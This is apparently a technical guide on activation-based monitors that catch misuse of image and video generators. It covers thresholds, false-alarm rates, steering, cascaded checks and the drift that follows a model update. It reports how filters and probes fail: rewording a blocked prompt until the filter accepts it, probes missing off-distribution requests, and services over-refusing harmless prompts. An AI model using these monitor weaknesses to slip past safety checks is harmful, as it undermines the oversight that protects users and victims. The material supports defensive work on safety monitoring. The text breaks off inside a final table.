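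The main limitation is that age is only a proxy for abuse. A detector for age should flag an adapter for children's book illustrations as readily as one made for abuse, so a host would have to combine it with a detector for sexual content, and nobody has published a test of that combination on real abuse adapters. The age detector rarely fires on unrelated material, though. When the researchers ran it on 627 harmless adapters for subjects such as birds, scenes and textures, none got a confident label. A method that looked only for unusual adapters, without any labels, scored 0.49 on age, so harmless-only detection fails here too, and detection depends on the stand-in labels.

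For material that a host may lawfully generate, such as a celebrity's face or a copyrighted character, Qiu and colleagues offer a more informative check. Without generating images, their system searches for prompts that line up with the inputs an adapter responds to most strongly. It then generates images for only a shortlist of these prompts, with and without the adapter, and keeps the prompt whose images are most consistent and differ most from the base model's. The host gets images of what the adapter was trained to draw, which a reviewer can judge far more easily than a score.

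## Setting the threshold and choosing what a flag triggers

A host screening an adapter can spend half an hour on one file, but a monitor on live traffic has to score every request as it runs. The operator has to decide what score triggers a flag and what the service does in response. These choices should be made together, because a threshold that would work very badly for blocking images can work well for selecting images for further review.

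### What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, round figures close to those of the better published detectors. Its precision depends almost entirely on how common misuse is:

| Share of requests that violate | Caught per million requests | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 94% |
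| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 27,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 29,700 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% |

The calculation is easier to do in odds:

odds that a flagged request violates = odds before the flag × recall / false-alarm rate

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is a violation by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 30 here. If one request in three is a violation, a flag raises the odds from 1:2 to 15:1. If one in 1,000 is, a flag raises them from 1:999 to 30:999, so a flagged request is still very unlikely to be a violation. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the factor only from 30 to 33, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would increase it to 300.

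OpenAI reported in September that it was generating 3 billion images a week. At that volume, if one request in 1,000 were violating, this monitor would catch 2.7 million violating images a week and flag about 90 million harmless ones. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the harmless images flagged to 300,000 a week and bring precision back up to 90%.

That assumes recall stays at 90%, but raising a monitor's threshold also makes it miss more violating requests. If the scores of harmless and violating requests follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 90% of violating requests at a 3% false-alarm rate catches only about 29% at 0.01%, where its precision is 74%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes, but an operator should expect a loss of this sort.

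Hardly any service publishes its base rate, but a test by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, indicates how high it can be. The group put decoy image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The tools recorded requests but produced no pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, they received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. Nearly 7% of the requests involved children and 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were attempts to undress someone in a photograph. Those attempts made up about 61% of all requests, and at that base rate the 3% monitor would have a precision of 98%.

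The share is probably a bit inflated, because the figures count requests rather than people, and a tool that never returns a picture encourages people to try again. A free tool may also attract users whom stricter services have turned away. Even if the true share were a third, a monitor that would be useless for blocking in ChatGPT would work quite well here. These sites may also need a monitor most, since seven of the nine most popular editing models on Hugging Face complied when AI Forensics asked them in plain words for a topless version of a person.

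An operator shouldn't copy a threshold from another service, or even from one feature to another. Misuse is likely to be much more common in edits to uploaded photographs of people than in requests to draw landscapes, and the two can have separate thresholds.

### Showing that false alarms are rare

A target of 0.01% is easy to write down and tedious to verify. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n harmless requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

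f ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the reasoning behind the recall bounds for the abuse adapters, applied to the other kind of error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a monitor has to get through 30,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. With one false alarm, it takes about 47,000 requests, and with three, about 78,000.

A monitor that only just meets the target, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01%, will nearly always fail this test because it raises three false alarms on average in 30,000 requests. A run with no false alarms is likely only if the true rate is several times lower.

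Published tests are much smaller than this. Li and colleagues measured their false-alarm rate on 300 harmless prompts, so even a test with no false alarms could only have shown that the rate was below 1%.

The requests also have to be independent and typical of what users type. Ten pictures from one prompt count as closer to one case than ten, and 30,000 captions from a photograph collection are a poor guide to users' prompts. The best source is the service's own traffic, with the monitor recording scores and blocking nothing. At OpenAI's volume, 30,000 images arrive in about six seconds, though a sample spread over a week would be more representative. If one request in 1,000 violates policy, the sample would contain about 30 violating pictures, and a good monitor would flag roughly 27 of them along with perhaps three harmless ones. A reviewer would have only about 30 flags to check but would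 need to judge them carefully, because calling three of the violating pictures harmless would double the measured false-alarm rate.

A builder with no live traffic has to generate the test set. On one graphics card, this takes under three days for still images, at about 8 seconds each, and a month for video clips, at the 85 seconds each that MagicTime needs.

Recall on live traffic is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because the misses are among the unflagged requests. With the 3% monitor and one violating request in 1,000, only about one unflagged picture in 9,700 is a miss, so finding ten misses would mean looking at about 97,000 pictures. It helps to sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses should be most common, and then weight the counts to correct for the uneven sampling.

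### What precision looks like in live use

The best public figures on precision in live use come from an ordinary image classifier rather than an internal monitor. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to vetted organisations. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) separates offline tests from evaluation on live traffic, and has a section on understanding precision in live traffic. The separation matters because precision depends on the share of images that are abusive, which users determine in live traffic but the test's builder chooses offline.

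Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

The drop in flags and the rise in precision are nearly the same finding. If the old tool made 100 flags and the new one makes 52 with the same number correct, precision rises by a factor of 100/52, or 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%, or the recall, since both tools could be missing the same images. The fall in false alarms also depends on the old tool's precision. If 10% of the old flags were correct, false alarms fell by 53%, and if 40% were, they fell by 80%.

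Early users of the classifier got different results. At fal, which runs generative models for other companies, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Neither figure measures the classifier's precision. Fal's covers only high-confidence flags and may not count abusive images that were already on a list. Invideo AI's counts bans, which are decisions about accounts and may need more than one bad image. The two companies' base rates surely differ too.

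Still, 72% precision is impressive for material this rare. If one image in 10,000 were abusive, a classifier with 90% recall would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.0035% of harmless images to reach that precision.

A single recall figure can also hide large differences between groups of people shown in the images. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed those images two and a half to four times as often. They credit OpenAI for publishing this when other developers of such classifiers publish no model card, and argue that similar gaps probably exist elsewhere.

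Changing the threshold can't by itself close a gap in recall between racial groups. Lowering it for everyone raises recall in every group but also causes more false alarms, and lowering it for one group requires the system to guess each child's race. The better remedy is more representative training data, which is hard to get when third parties control the data. Anyone testing an internal monitor should break down recall by the group of people depicted as well as by the type of content.

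### Matching the response to the cost of being wrong

A service should act on a flag when the expected harm of ignoring it is greater than the expected harm of acting on it. If P is the probability that the request violates the rules, that means acting when

P > C / (C + M)

where C is the harm done by acting against a harmless request and M the harm done by letting a violating one through. If M is 20 times C, the service should act whenever P is above 1/21, or about 5%. With one violating request in 1,000, a flag from the 3% monitor gives P = 2.9%, which is not enough to justify blocking even on those terms.

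C depends heavily on the response:

| Response | What a harmless user loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the generation | The picture | Leaves no picture to review |
| Steer it towards something acceptable | The exact picture they wanted | Some forbidden content survives |
| Send it to a slower automatic check | A little time | No better than the slower check |
| Send it to a person | Time and some privacy | People are slow and expensive |
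| Warn the user or pause the account | Access to the service | A mistake amounts to an accusation |

Stopping generation early saves the most computation, and for CSAM it may be the only defensible choice. But if the monitor stops the process at step 10 of 50, the reviewer has only a prompt, a score and a latent that looks like noise. The operator can rerun a request flagged for ordinary nudity or gore from the saved seed to see what it would have produced, but can't lawfully do this for CSAM, as with the abuse adapters. The service's measured precision will therefore omit the category where mistakes are most serious.

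A user whose picture is blocked can try again. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being caught and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture through. A service therefore has to count flags by account as well as act on each one. When ChatGPT flags an attempt to find abuse material, it removes the conversation, shows a warning that points the user to specialist help, and pauses access for 24 hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* adds that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and reports to law enforcement. Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but multiplying the odds overstates their strength, because an innocent user who works on one subject will set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

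Human review capacity runs out quickly. If a reviewer takes ten seconds per picture, the 93 million weekly flags from the 3% monitor at OpenAI's volume would occupy about 6,400 people full time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and the same recall, about 200 people could do the work, but almost every picture they saw would be forbidden. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks for investigators who see a lot of this material.

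When reviewers are the bottleneck, it makes sense to base the threshold on how many images they can review. If they can review 10,000 a week, they should look at the 10,000 with the highest scores, and the lowest of those scores is the threshold. OpenAI's CSAM classifier produces risk scores for ranking images, and the Google tool in OpenAI's developer guide assigns each file a review priority.

OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags and send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop, a free program for both tasks, which should help small hosts. Coop is for reviewing finished images, so it would work with an internal monitor's flags only when there is an image to review.

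### Steering instead of stopping

Steering changes the activations during generation to make the picture acceptable. A harmless user flagged by mistake still gets a picture, so the operator can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate than with blocking. SafeCA's gate is one example. Two other methods are built on opposite assumptions about whether steering needs a detector.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) observed that pushing every request in a fixed direction often spoils harmless pictures. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, switches on only when the activations look unsafe:

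new activation = z + α × C × (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z is the activation at one image position, z̄ is the average over all positions, and T is a small trained network that maps unsafe averages to safe ones. The strength is α, and C is either 1 or 0. When C is 0 at every layer and step, the generator makes the same picture it would have made without the intervention. Training penalises T for moving activations that were already safe, so setting C to 1 by mistake should do limited damage.

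C is effectively a monitor, with its own cut-off at each steered layer. One version sets C to 1 when z̄ lies within a certain Mahalanobis distance of the average unsafe example, such as the distance that includes 95% of unsafe examples. An older method sets a separate range for each channel, which draws a box around the unsafe examples but also includes readings that don't resemble them. In the earlier example of two channels that nearly always rise and fall together, a box from −2 to 2 on each channel includes the reading (1, −1), though its Mahalanobis distance of 4.5 puts it far outside the group.

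A region that contains 95% of unsafe examples roughly fixes recall but leaves the false-alarm rate open. Cut-offs set from harmless examples do the reverse. To find the region's false-alarm rate, an operator would have to run harmless requests through the system and count how often C switches on. The paper's 2,300 pairs of prompts would make a demanding test because the prompts in each pair differ as little as possible, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika in the middle, or an indoor garden for lettuce and one for marijuana.

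Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that the method significantly reduced successful attacks while preserving image quality on both the diffusion transformer Z-Image and the autoregressive generator Infinity. Infinity is the more interesting case because it has no denoising steps, which most of the monitors described so far depend on.

The other method, REINS, steers every request instead of using a gate. In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) generate videos from risky prompts, label them with a safety classifier, and find the single direction in the activations that best separates safe from unsafe. During the early denoising steps of each new request, they add a multiple of that direction to every position at one block. They then rescale each channel to its original size, because the addition alone can oversaturate the colours.

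REINS has no threshold to set and no false-alarm rate, but it slightly changes every harmless clip. To limit these changes, Kundu and colleagues try several blocks and keep the one with the highest share of safe videos among those that keep visual and motion quality within a set tolerance. They evaluated the method on nine video models with 1.3 to 5 billion parameters.

Information about safety grew steadily towards the end of the network, but steering worked best about halfway through, because too few blocks remain to act on a later change. This supports the suspicion that UVR and SafeDIG differ on where to intervene partly because reading activations and changing them work best at different depths. It also suggests that a monitor could read a later block at one step and, only for flagged requests, steer an earlier block from the next step on. This would leave most harmless clips alone,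 but it would not steer the first step of flagged ones.

Many forbidden videos got past SafeCA, so a service that steers still needs to check the finished output, as OpenAI already does for images in ChatGPT. Steering also produces no record of misuse unless the operator logs the flags separately.

### Using a weak monitor to choose what a better one checks

A false alarm does the least harm when a flag only triggers a second, more accurate check. A monitor with a precision of 2.9% can therefore still be useful. It flags about 3% of all traffic, so a slower check that runs only on flagged pictures can take about 30 times as long per picture as one that runs on everything, for the same total computing time.

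Suppose the slower check has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on ordinary traffic. For a million requests, 1,000 of them violating:

| Arrangement | Pictures the slower check sees | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower check on everything | 1,000,000 | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |
| Monitor first, unrelated errors | 30,870 | 855 | 90 | 90% |
| Monitor first, shared errors | 30,870 | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |

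If the two checks make unrelated errors, combining them takes less compute and is more precise than running the slower check alone, but it misses about a tenth of the misuse the slower check would catch. The overall false-alarm rate is 3% × 0.3%, or 0.009%, which is the level a large service needs.

In the last row, the monitor also flags every harmless picture that the slower check wrongly flags. This might happen with a surgical photograph, which has the features of gore at every stage of the process. The monitor then screens out only pictures that the slower check would have cleared anyway, so precision doesn't improve. The arrangement still saves computation and may be worth having for that reason, but it wrongly blocks nearly 3,000 pictures per million, not the 90 that multiplying the two false-alarm rates would predict.

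The true figure will usually fall between the two rows. To find it, the operator has to measure the slower check's false-alarm rate on harmless pictures that the monitor flagged, not on ordinary traffic. In this example, that rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%. It is more likely to be near 0.3% if the slower check uses different evidence from the monitor, for example if it examines the finished pixels while the monitor reads early activations.

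Here, by contrast, the pair catches more when the monitor and the slower check miss the same pictures. If the slower check's 50 misses are all among the monitor's 100, the pair catches 900, and if they are all different, it catches 850. Either way, the pair catches nothing that the slower check would miss if it ran on every picture. An operator who wants more recall than the existing output filter has must let the monitor act on its own flags, and then no second check screens out its false alarms.

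### When to check a video that is still being made

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from live video. Some video generators release a clip in short chunks as each is ready, so a check on the finished clip comes too late. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures defences by exposure, the number of harmful frames the viewer sees before the defence acts.

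Their generator, Self-Forcing, makes 81 frames in seven chunks, about five seconds of video. The monitor reads block 10 of 30 at the last denoising step of each chunk, before the decoder turns it into frames, and a small network scores it. When the score passes the threshold, the system decodes the chunk and shows it to a video language model, which decides whether to release it or stop the stream. They ran 374 unsafe and 225 harmless streams:

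| Defence | Harmful frames shown, on average | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Monitor alone, stopping the stream | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
| Monitor, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Monitor, then a detector for single frames | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 |

The monitor combined with the video model makes fewer errors of both kinds than the monitor alone. A false alarm triggers only one call to the video model, so the threshold can be far lower than when a flag stops the stream, and the monitor passes on more of the harmful chunks. Checking randomly chosen chunks with the same budget left 37.20 harmful frames, so nearly all of the benefit comes from using the monitor to choose which chunks to check. With a budget of about 40 frames per harmless stream, half of what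 checking everything requires, exposure fell to the same 0.91.

The single-frame detector's row shows why the slower check has to analyze movement. A hand reaching towards a stove looks ordinary in any single frame. Harmful sequences of actions were the hardest category even with the video model.

Setting the threshold needs care because each chunk of a stream is another chance for a false alarm. If each chunk of a harmless stream had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, 19% of seven-chunk streams and 47% of 21-chunk streams would have at least one. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on the highest score in each harmless stream instead of on single-chunk scores. They then apply the same kind of rank rule as Li and colleagues, but use it to limit how many harmless streams trigger a check rather than how many get interrupted.

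Adding up evidence from chunk to chunk, which in theory detects a change fastest, did worse than judging each chunk by its own score at both stream lengths tested.

The 0.4% interruption rate is one stream out of 225, so by the rule for one false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. The video model is one of the five detectors whose combined verdict defines which chunks are harmful, so the defences that use it have a built-in advantage. Cao and colleagues checked the combined verdict against 50 human participants and found 96.1% precision and 82.8% recall. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the defences that use the video model still have an advantage.

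A prompt filter did better than any of these defences on plainly worded requests. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts and none of the harmless ones, and the eight it passed produced no harmful frames. Cao and colleagues then had a model reword the blocked requests until the filter accepted them, which worked for 154. The resulting streams averaged 14.93 harmful frames with no defence, 2.59 with the monitor and video model together, and 1.67 with the video model run on every chunk. When disturbing imagery began in the first chunk, however, the monitor and video model removed none of the average 6.29 harmful frames, and running the video model on every chunk did about as badly.

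## Deciding whether a flag means misuse or a harmless change

A flag means only that a score passed a threshold. Misuse can raise the score, but so can harmless changes, such as a new sampler (the rule for turning each noise prediction into the next latent), a first wave of users who write in Vietnamese, or a medical publisher that needs pictures of wounds. When flags become more frequent, an operator has to find the cause before acting on them.

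### How harmless changes move the readings

Almost any ordinary change to a service or its users moves some activation statistic:

| Harmless change | What it moves |
|---|---|
| New language or style | The prompt's vectors, and with them attention outputs and entropy |
| Medical, artistic or news subject | The same channels that forbidden content moves |
| Another resolution or clip length | Norms, entropy, the share of attention on the text, any maximum over positions |
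| Another sampler or step count | The amount of noise left at a given step number |
| Another guidance scale | The latent, from the second step on |
| Compressed weights | Every activation, usually by a little |
| An adapter | Every layer from the first one it changes, for every prompt |
| A new model version | Everything, and the probe may no longer fit at all |

Resolution affects attention to the prompt as well as the norm. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has 333 text tokens, and a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 4,096 image tokens. If every image position spread its attention evenly, the text would receive 7.5% of the weight. At 512 × 512 pixels there are 1,024 image tokens, and the text's share would be 24.5%. Real attention is far from even, but a monitor that measures attention to the prompt's words will probably give a higher reading for the smaller picture, even if both show the same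 tulip.

Thresholds tied to step numbers cause similar trouble. Many newer generators mix the clean latent and the noise in straight proportion, so with evenly spaced steps the latent is 80% noise after 10 steps of 50, but 60% noise after 10 steps of 25. A threshold set for step 10 of the longer run would then apply to a latent that is 40% clean instead of 20%. The paper introducing *SafeRedir* (2026), a method for steering generators away from unsafe content, reports that detectors reading only the latent do little better than guessing at early steps and improve later. SafeRedir's own detector takes the step as an input. A monitor with fixed thresholds could instead tie them to the noise level.

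Guidance affects activations more indirectly. At the first step, the network receives the same noise at any guidance scale, because the software applies the scale only afterward, when it combines the predictions made with and without the prompt. A monitor that reads only the first step would therefore not detect a change in guidance, but one that reads steps 5, 10 and 15 would get activations computed from latents that the change has altered.

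Harmless adapters certainly move activations in image generators, since Africa and colleagues could tell innocent adapters apart by their average activations.

Published tests of the detectors don't cover most of the other settings. Li and colleagues ran each of their five generators with one sampler, one guidance scale, one resolution and 50 steps. Yang and colleagues tested In-Generation Detection on one model, at step 5 of 50. Each statistic that Liang and colleagues store for SafeCA is specific to one step, so an operator who halved the number of steps would compare new readings with statistics from the wrong noise levels.

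The rank rule that Li and colleagues use to limit false alarms assumes that live harmless requests come from the same mix as the calibration prompts, so it doesn't protect against false alarms caused by a change in that mix.

### Harmless requests that look forbidden

Some subjects set off a detector because they really do resemble forbidden material. The best measurements of this come from commercial image services, which use filters on prompts and finished pictures. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, collected harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft, and wrote a harmful counterpart for each. They ran about 1,800 of each kind through five systems:

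| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

These figures are useful for comparing systems, but the systems are old and the harmless prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, because the researchers kept only those that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. The two DALL-E rows use the same generator, so most of the gap between them probably comes from stricter filtering in ChatGPT, as the researchers suspect. A monitor's false-alarm rate will also depend on how strict the operator makes it.

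Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but 3% of those about public information on organisations. For illegal activities, it refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones. By the odds formula used for setting thresholds, a refusal of a prompt about illegal activities multiplied the odds of misuse by 58.4/72.5, or about 0.8, so it was weak evidence that the request was harmless.

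Internal monitors also flag harmless prompts, though less often. Li and colleagues' detector flagged 5.3% and 8.3% of the harmless lookalike prompts from OVERT. On the same prompts, Wukong flagged 20.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In-Generation Detection flagged about 16% on both models, and a plain text classifier flagged 38.4%. Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms on a service with many medical or news customers.

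### Probes away from their training data

Researchers have studied this problem far more in language models, where probes read the activations that a written request produces. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training. But a probe on the largest Llama model, trained on one set of forbidden questions, recognised only 0.5% of the malicious requests in a different set. It also passed 94.6% of unfamiliar harmless instructions, so an operator watching only the number of flags would not have noticed the failure.

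One study tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious request while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless questions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Apparently the probes were responding to how malicious requests are phrased in these datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

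*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the loss more systematically, with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. It compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the collections and holds out a random fifth, with holding out one whole collection at a time. For a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.996 with the random split and 0.912 with whole collections held out. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

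Fomin merged two of the collections for this test, leaving 17. Eleven of these were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any feature that identified one of them also indicated whether its examples were malicious. A classifier could identify the collection from the activations 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identified each collection, but none closed the gap.

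Longer inputs can break a probe too. Google DeepMind's Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts for training and then tested on very long ones, where the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless flagged, short | Harmless flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
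|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest value for each of 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt hides a malicious sentence among a million harmless tokens, but taking the maximum gives the probe a million chances to raise a false alarm. One compromise is to average the scores within each short window and take the highest average. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

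A probe can become less accurate when the model changes, even if the requests stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve routine ways. These included compressing the weights (quantisation), adding LoRA adapters, and training an adapter on top of compressed weights (QLoRA). Across 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, monitored subject and training sample, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the cases with compression alone, about 43% of those with LoRA and 54% of those with QLoRA.

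How much an update damaged a probe depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information had a large drop in performance, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Probes retrained on the changed model recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived. In a separate repair test, realigning the new activations with the old ones without using labels fixed all 111 damaged cases that needed repair.

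Probes still compare reasonably well with the alternatives. At the same false-alarm rate, Fomin's probes detected malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs better than two dedicated text classifiers and a language model acting as judge. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found that probes generalised about as well as text classifiers and made different mistakes. Text classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, so replacing a probe with one doesn't remove that problem.

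Varied training data helps. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts that included other languages, ciphers and jailbreak templates (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They tested the probes on some disguises left out of training and on 2,500 successful attacks by human testers. Their better probes did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute. However, the testers had been attacking other classifiers, and the researchers warn that probes might do worse under direct attack.

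A simpler method is to append an instruction to classify the request and apply the probe there. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found that this raised the probe's AUROC on unseen collections by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The gain is much smaller than the gaps Fomin found earlier.

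### What carries over to image generators

The problem with mixed collections carries over most directly, because image researchers build their data the same way. In-Generation Detection, for example, uses art prompts and photo captions. Fomin's test would suit such detectors well. A builder with violating prompts from five sources would train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each source had been used for testing.

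The data needs a similar split by language. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested probes for violence and harassment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked how well a probe trained on English passages worked on other languages, and vice versa. An image service could copy this design with translated prompts, but native speakers would need to check the translations, since a clumsy translation also changes the style.

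The evidence on updates applies less directly to image and video generators. Harmless adapters change a generator's activations, but nobody has measured how often that breaks a frozen monitor. Duan's 43% is a reason to check the monitor after every adapter, but it is a poor estimate of what the check will find. Compressing the weights is probably safer than adding an adapter in image models too, but a generator feeds its own output back in for dozens of steps, so small errors might build up in a way they can't when a model reads a prompt once.

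High-resolution images and long clips resemble Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, at least arithmetically. SafeCA averages over all positions, so a forbidden detail that fills a tenth of a five-second clip fills only a fiftieth of a 25-second one. A monitor that used the single highest-scoring position would have the opposite problem, since more positions give more chances for a false alarm. Both points are inferences from how averages and maximums work. Attention between image positions might also spread the signal more widely than a sentence's signal spreads through a long document.

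Appending the instruction to the prompt doesn't work for a diffusion model, because the added words would change the picture. It could work in a service where a language model processes the request before the generator does.

A probe that reads a prompt once has no equivalent of the sampler, step count or guidance settings, so an operator has to measure their effects in its own system.

### Finding the cause of a rise in flags

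It makes sense to check the system first, because that takes little compute and involves no users. The operator keeps a fixed set of, say, 800 harmless requests and 200 lawful ones that violate its policy, stored with their seeds and all settings, and replays the set whenever flags rise or anything changes. An unchanged generator gives the same scores each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The monitor reads only early steps, so the replay can stop there. By the timings of Li and colleagues, running 1,000 requests to step 15 on one graphics card takes about half an hour on SDXL and six and a half hours on Z-Image.

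The operator should run the set twice, once with the stored settings and once with the service's current defaults. If the scores move under the stored settings, somebody has changed the weights, the software or the monitor. If they move only under the current defaults, the cause is a changed setting. If they don't move at all, the requests have changed.

A change in the mix of requests is often harmless too. Suppose a service flags 0.4% of English prompts and 3% of Vietnamese ones. If the Vietnamese share of traffic grows from 2% to 20%, the overall rate roughly doubles, from 0.45% to 0.92%, although neither group's rate has changed. Breaking down the flag rate by language, resolution, sampler, adapter and model version will usually reveal such a shift within minutes, but it won't show whether the Vietnamese flags are correct.

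To find out what triggered a flag, the operator can regenerate the request with, for example, ten new seeds, then try a matched harmless prompt. The matched prompt changes only the subject and keeps the language, length, style and settings, so "a watercolour of an open knee operation, with Vietnamese labels" becomes "a watercolour of a folded umbrella, with Vietnamese labels".

| Original prompt, new seeds | Matched prompt | Likely cause |
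|---|---|---|
| Flags on most seeds | No flags | The subject |
| Flags on most seeds | Flags as well | The language, style or settings |
| Flags on one or two seeds | No flags | A borderline subject, or chance |

This is the bomb-and-bread test applied to pictures. It should use several matched prompts, since any one substitute may be odd in its own way. A clear result in the first row doesn't establish misuse, because the picture of the knee operation may be for a nursing textbook. An operator can't lawfully regenerate suspected sexual images of children, and has to send those flags straight to the people authorised to handle them.

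Next, the operator draws a random sample of flagged generations, lets them finish without showing them to the user, and has people label the results. The sample has to be random because the highest-scoring flags contain far more violations than the average flag, so estimating precision from them would greatly overestimate it. Seeing a flag's score may also sway the reviewer's label.

To apply some rules, a reviewer needs the prompt as well as the picture. Cheng and colleagues gave their automatic judges both, because a breach of privacy or a discriminatory image can look innocent without the prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* similarly found that, for videos that start from a supplied picture, a filter on the text stopped more than a filter on the starting frame in categories such as self-harm and privacy, since the harmful instruction was usually in the text.

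The number of accounts behind the flags also helps to separate misuse from a harmless change. A new sampler or a new language should raise flags across thousands of users, most of them flagged once. If 40,000 flags come from 31,000 accounts, something has probably changed for everybody. If they come from 900, a small group is doing something unusual, which may be misuse or a studio making a war film. The sequence of requests helps to tell these apart. Someone who keeps rewording a refused request until it gets through is more likely to be misusing the service than an illustrator who sends forty plainly worded variations on one operation. Neither pattern is proof, and a service that bans accounts on flag counts alone will ban some illustrators.

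The last question is whether the picture breaks a rule in its context. A nude may be allowed or not depending on whether the account passed an age check, whether the person depicted consented, and where the service operates. A picture of a massacre can be propaganda or journalism, depending on who publishes it and with what caption. A person or a model given the policy can weigh these facts if the service has them, but even an accurate probe can't, because the activations don't contain them.

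### A sampler change, worked through

Suppose a service switches to a faster sampler, and flags rise from 0.5% to 4% of traffic. Before the switch, reviews had found that 60% of flags were correct. The operator now reviews 200 random flags raised after the switch and finds 12 violations, or 6%.

| Per million requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Violating requests among the flags | 3,000 | 2,400 |
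| Harmless requests among the flags | 2,000 | 37,600 |

Flags have increased eightfold and harmless flags nearly nineteenfold, but flagged requests that break the rules have gone from 0.30% of traffic to an estimated 0.24%. Because only 200 flags were reviewed, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.13% to 0.41%. That range includes the old 0.30%, so the rise in flags is not evidence of more misuse.

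A different review would have pointed to misuse:

| Violations in 200 flags | Violating flags as a share of traffic | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
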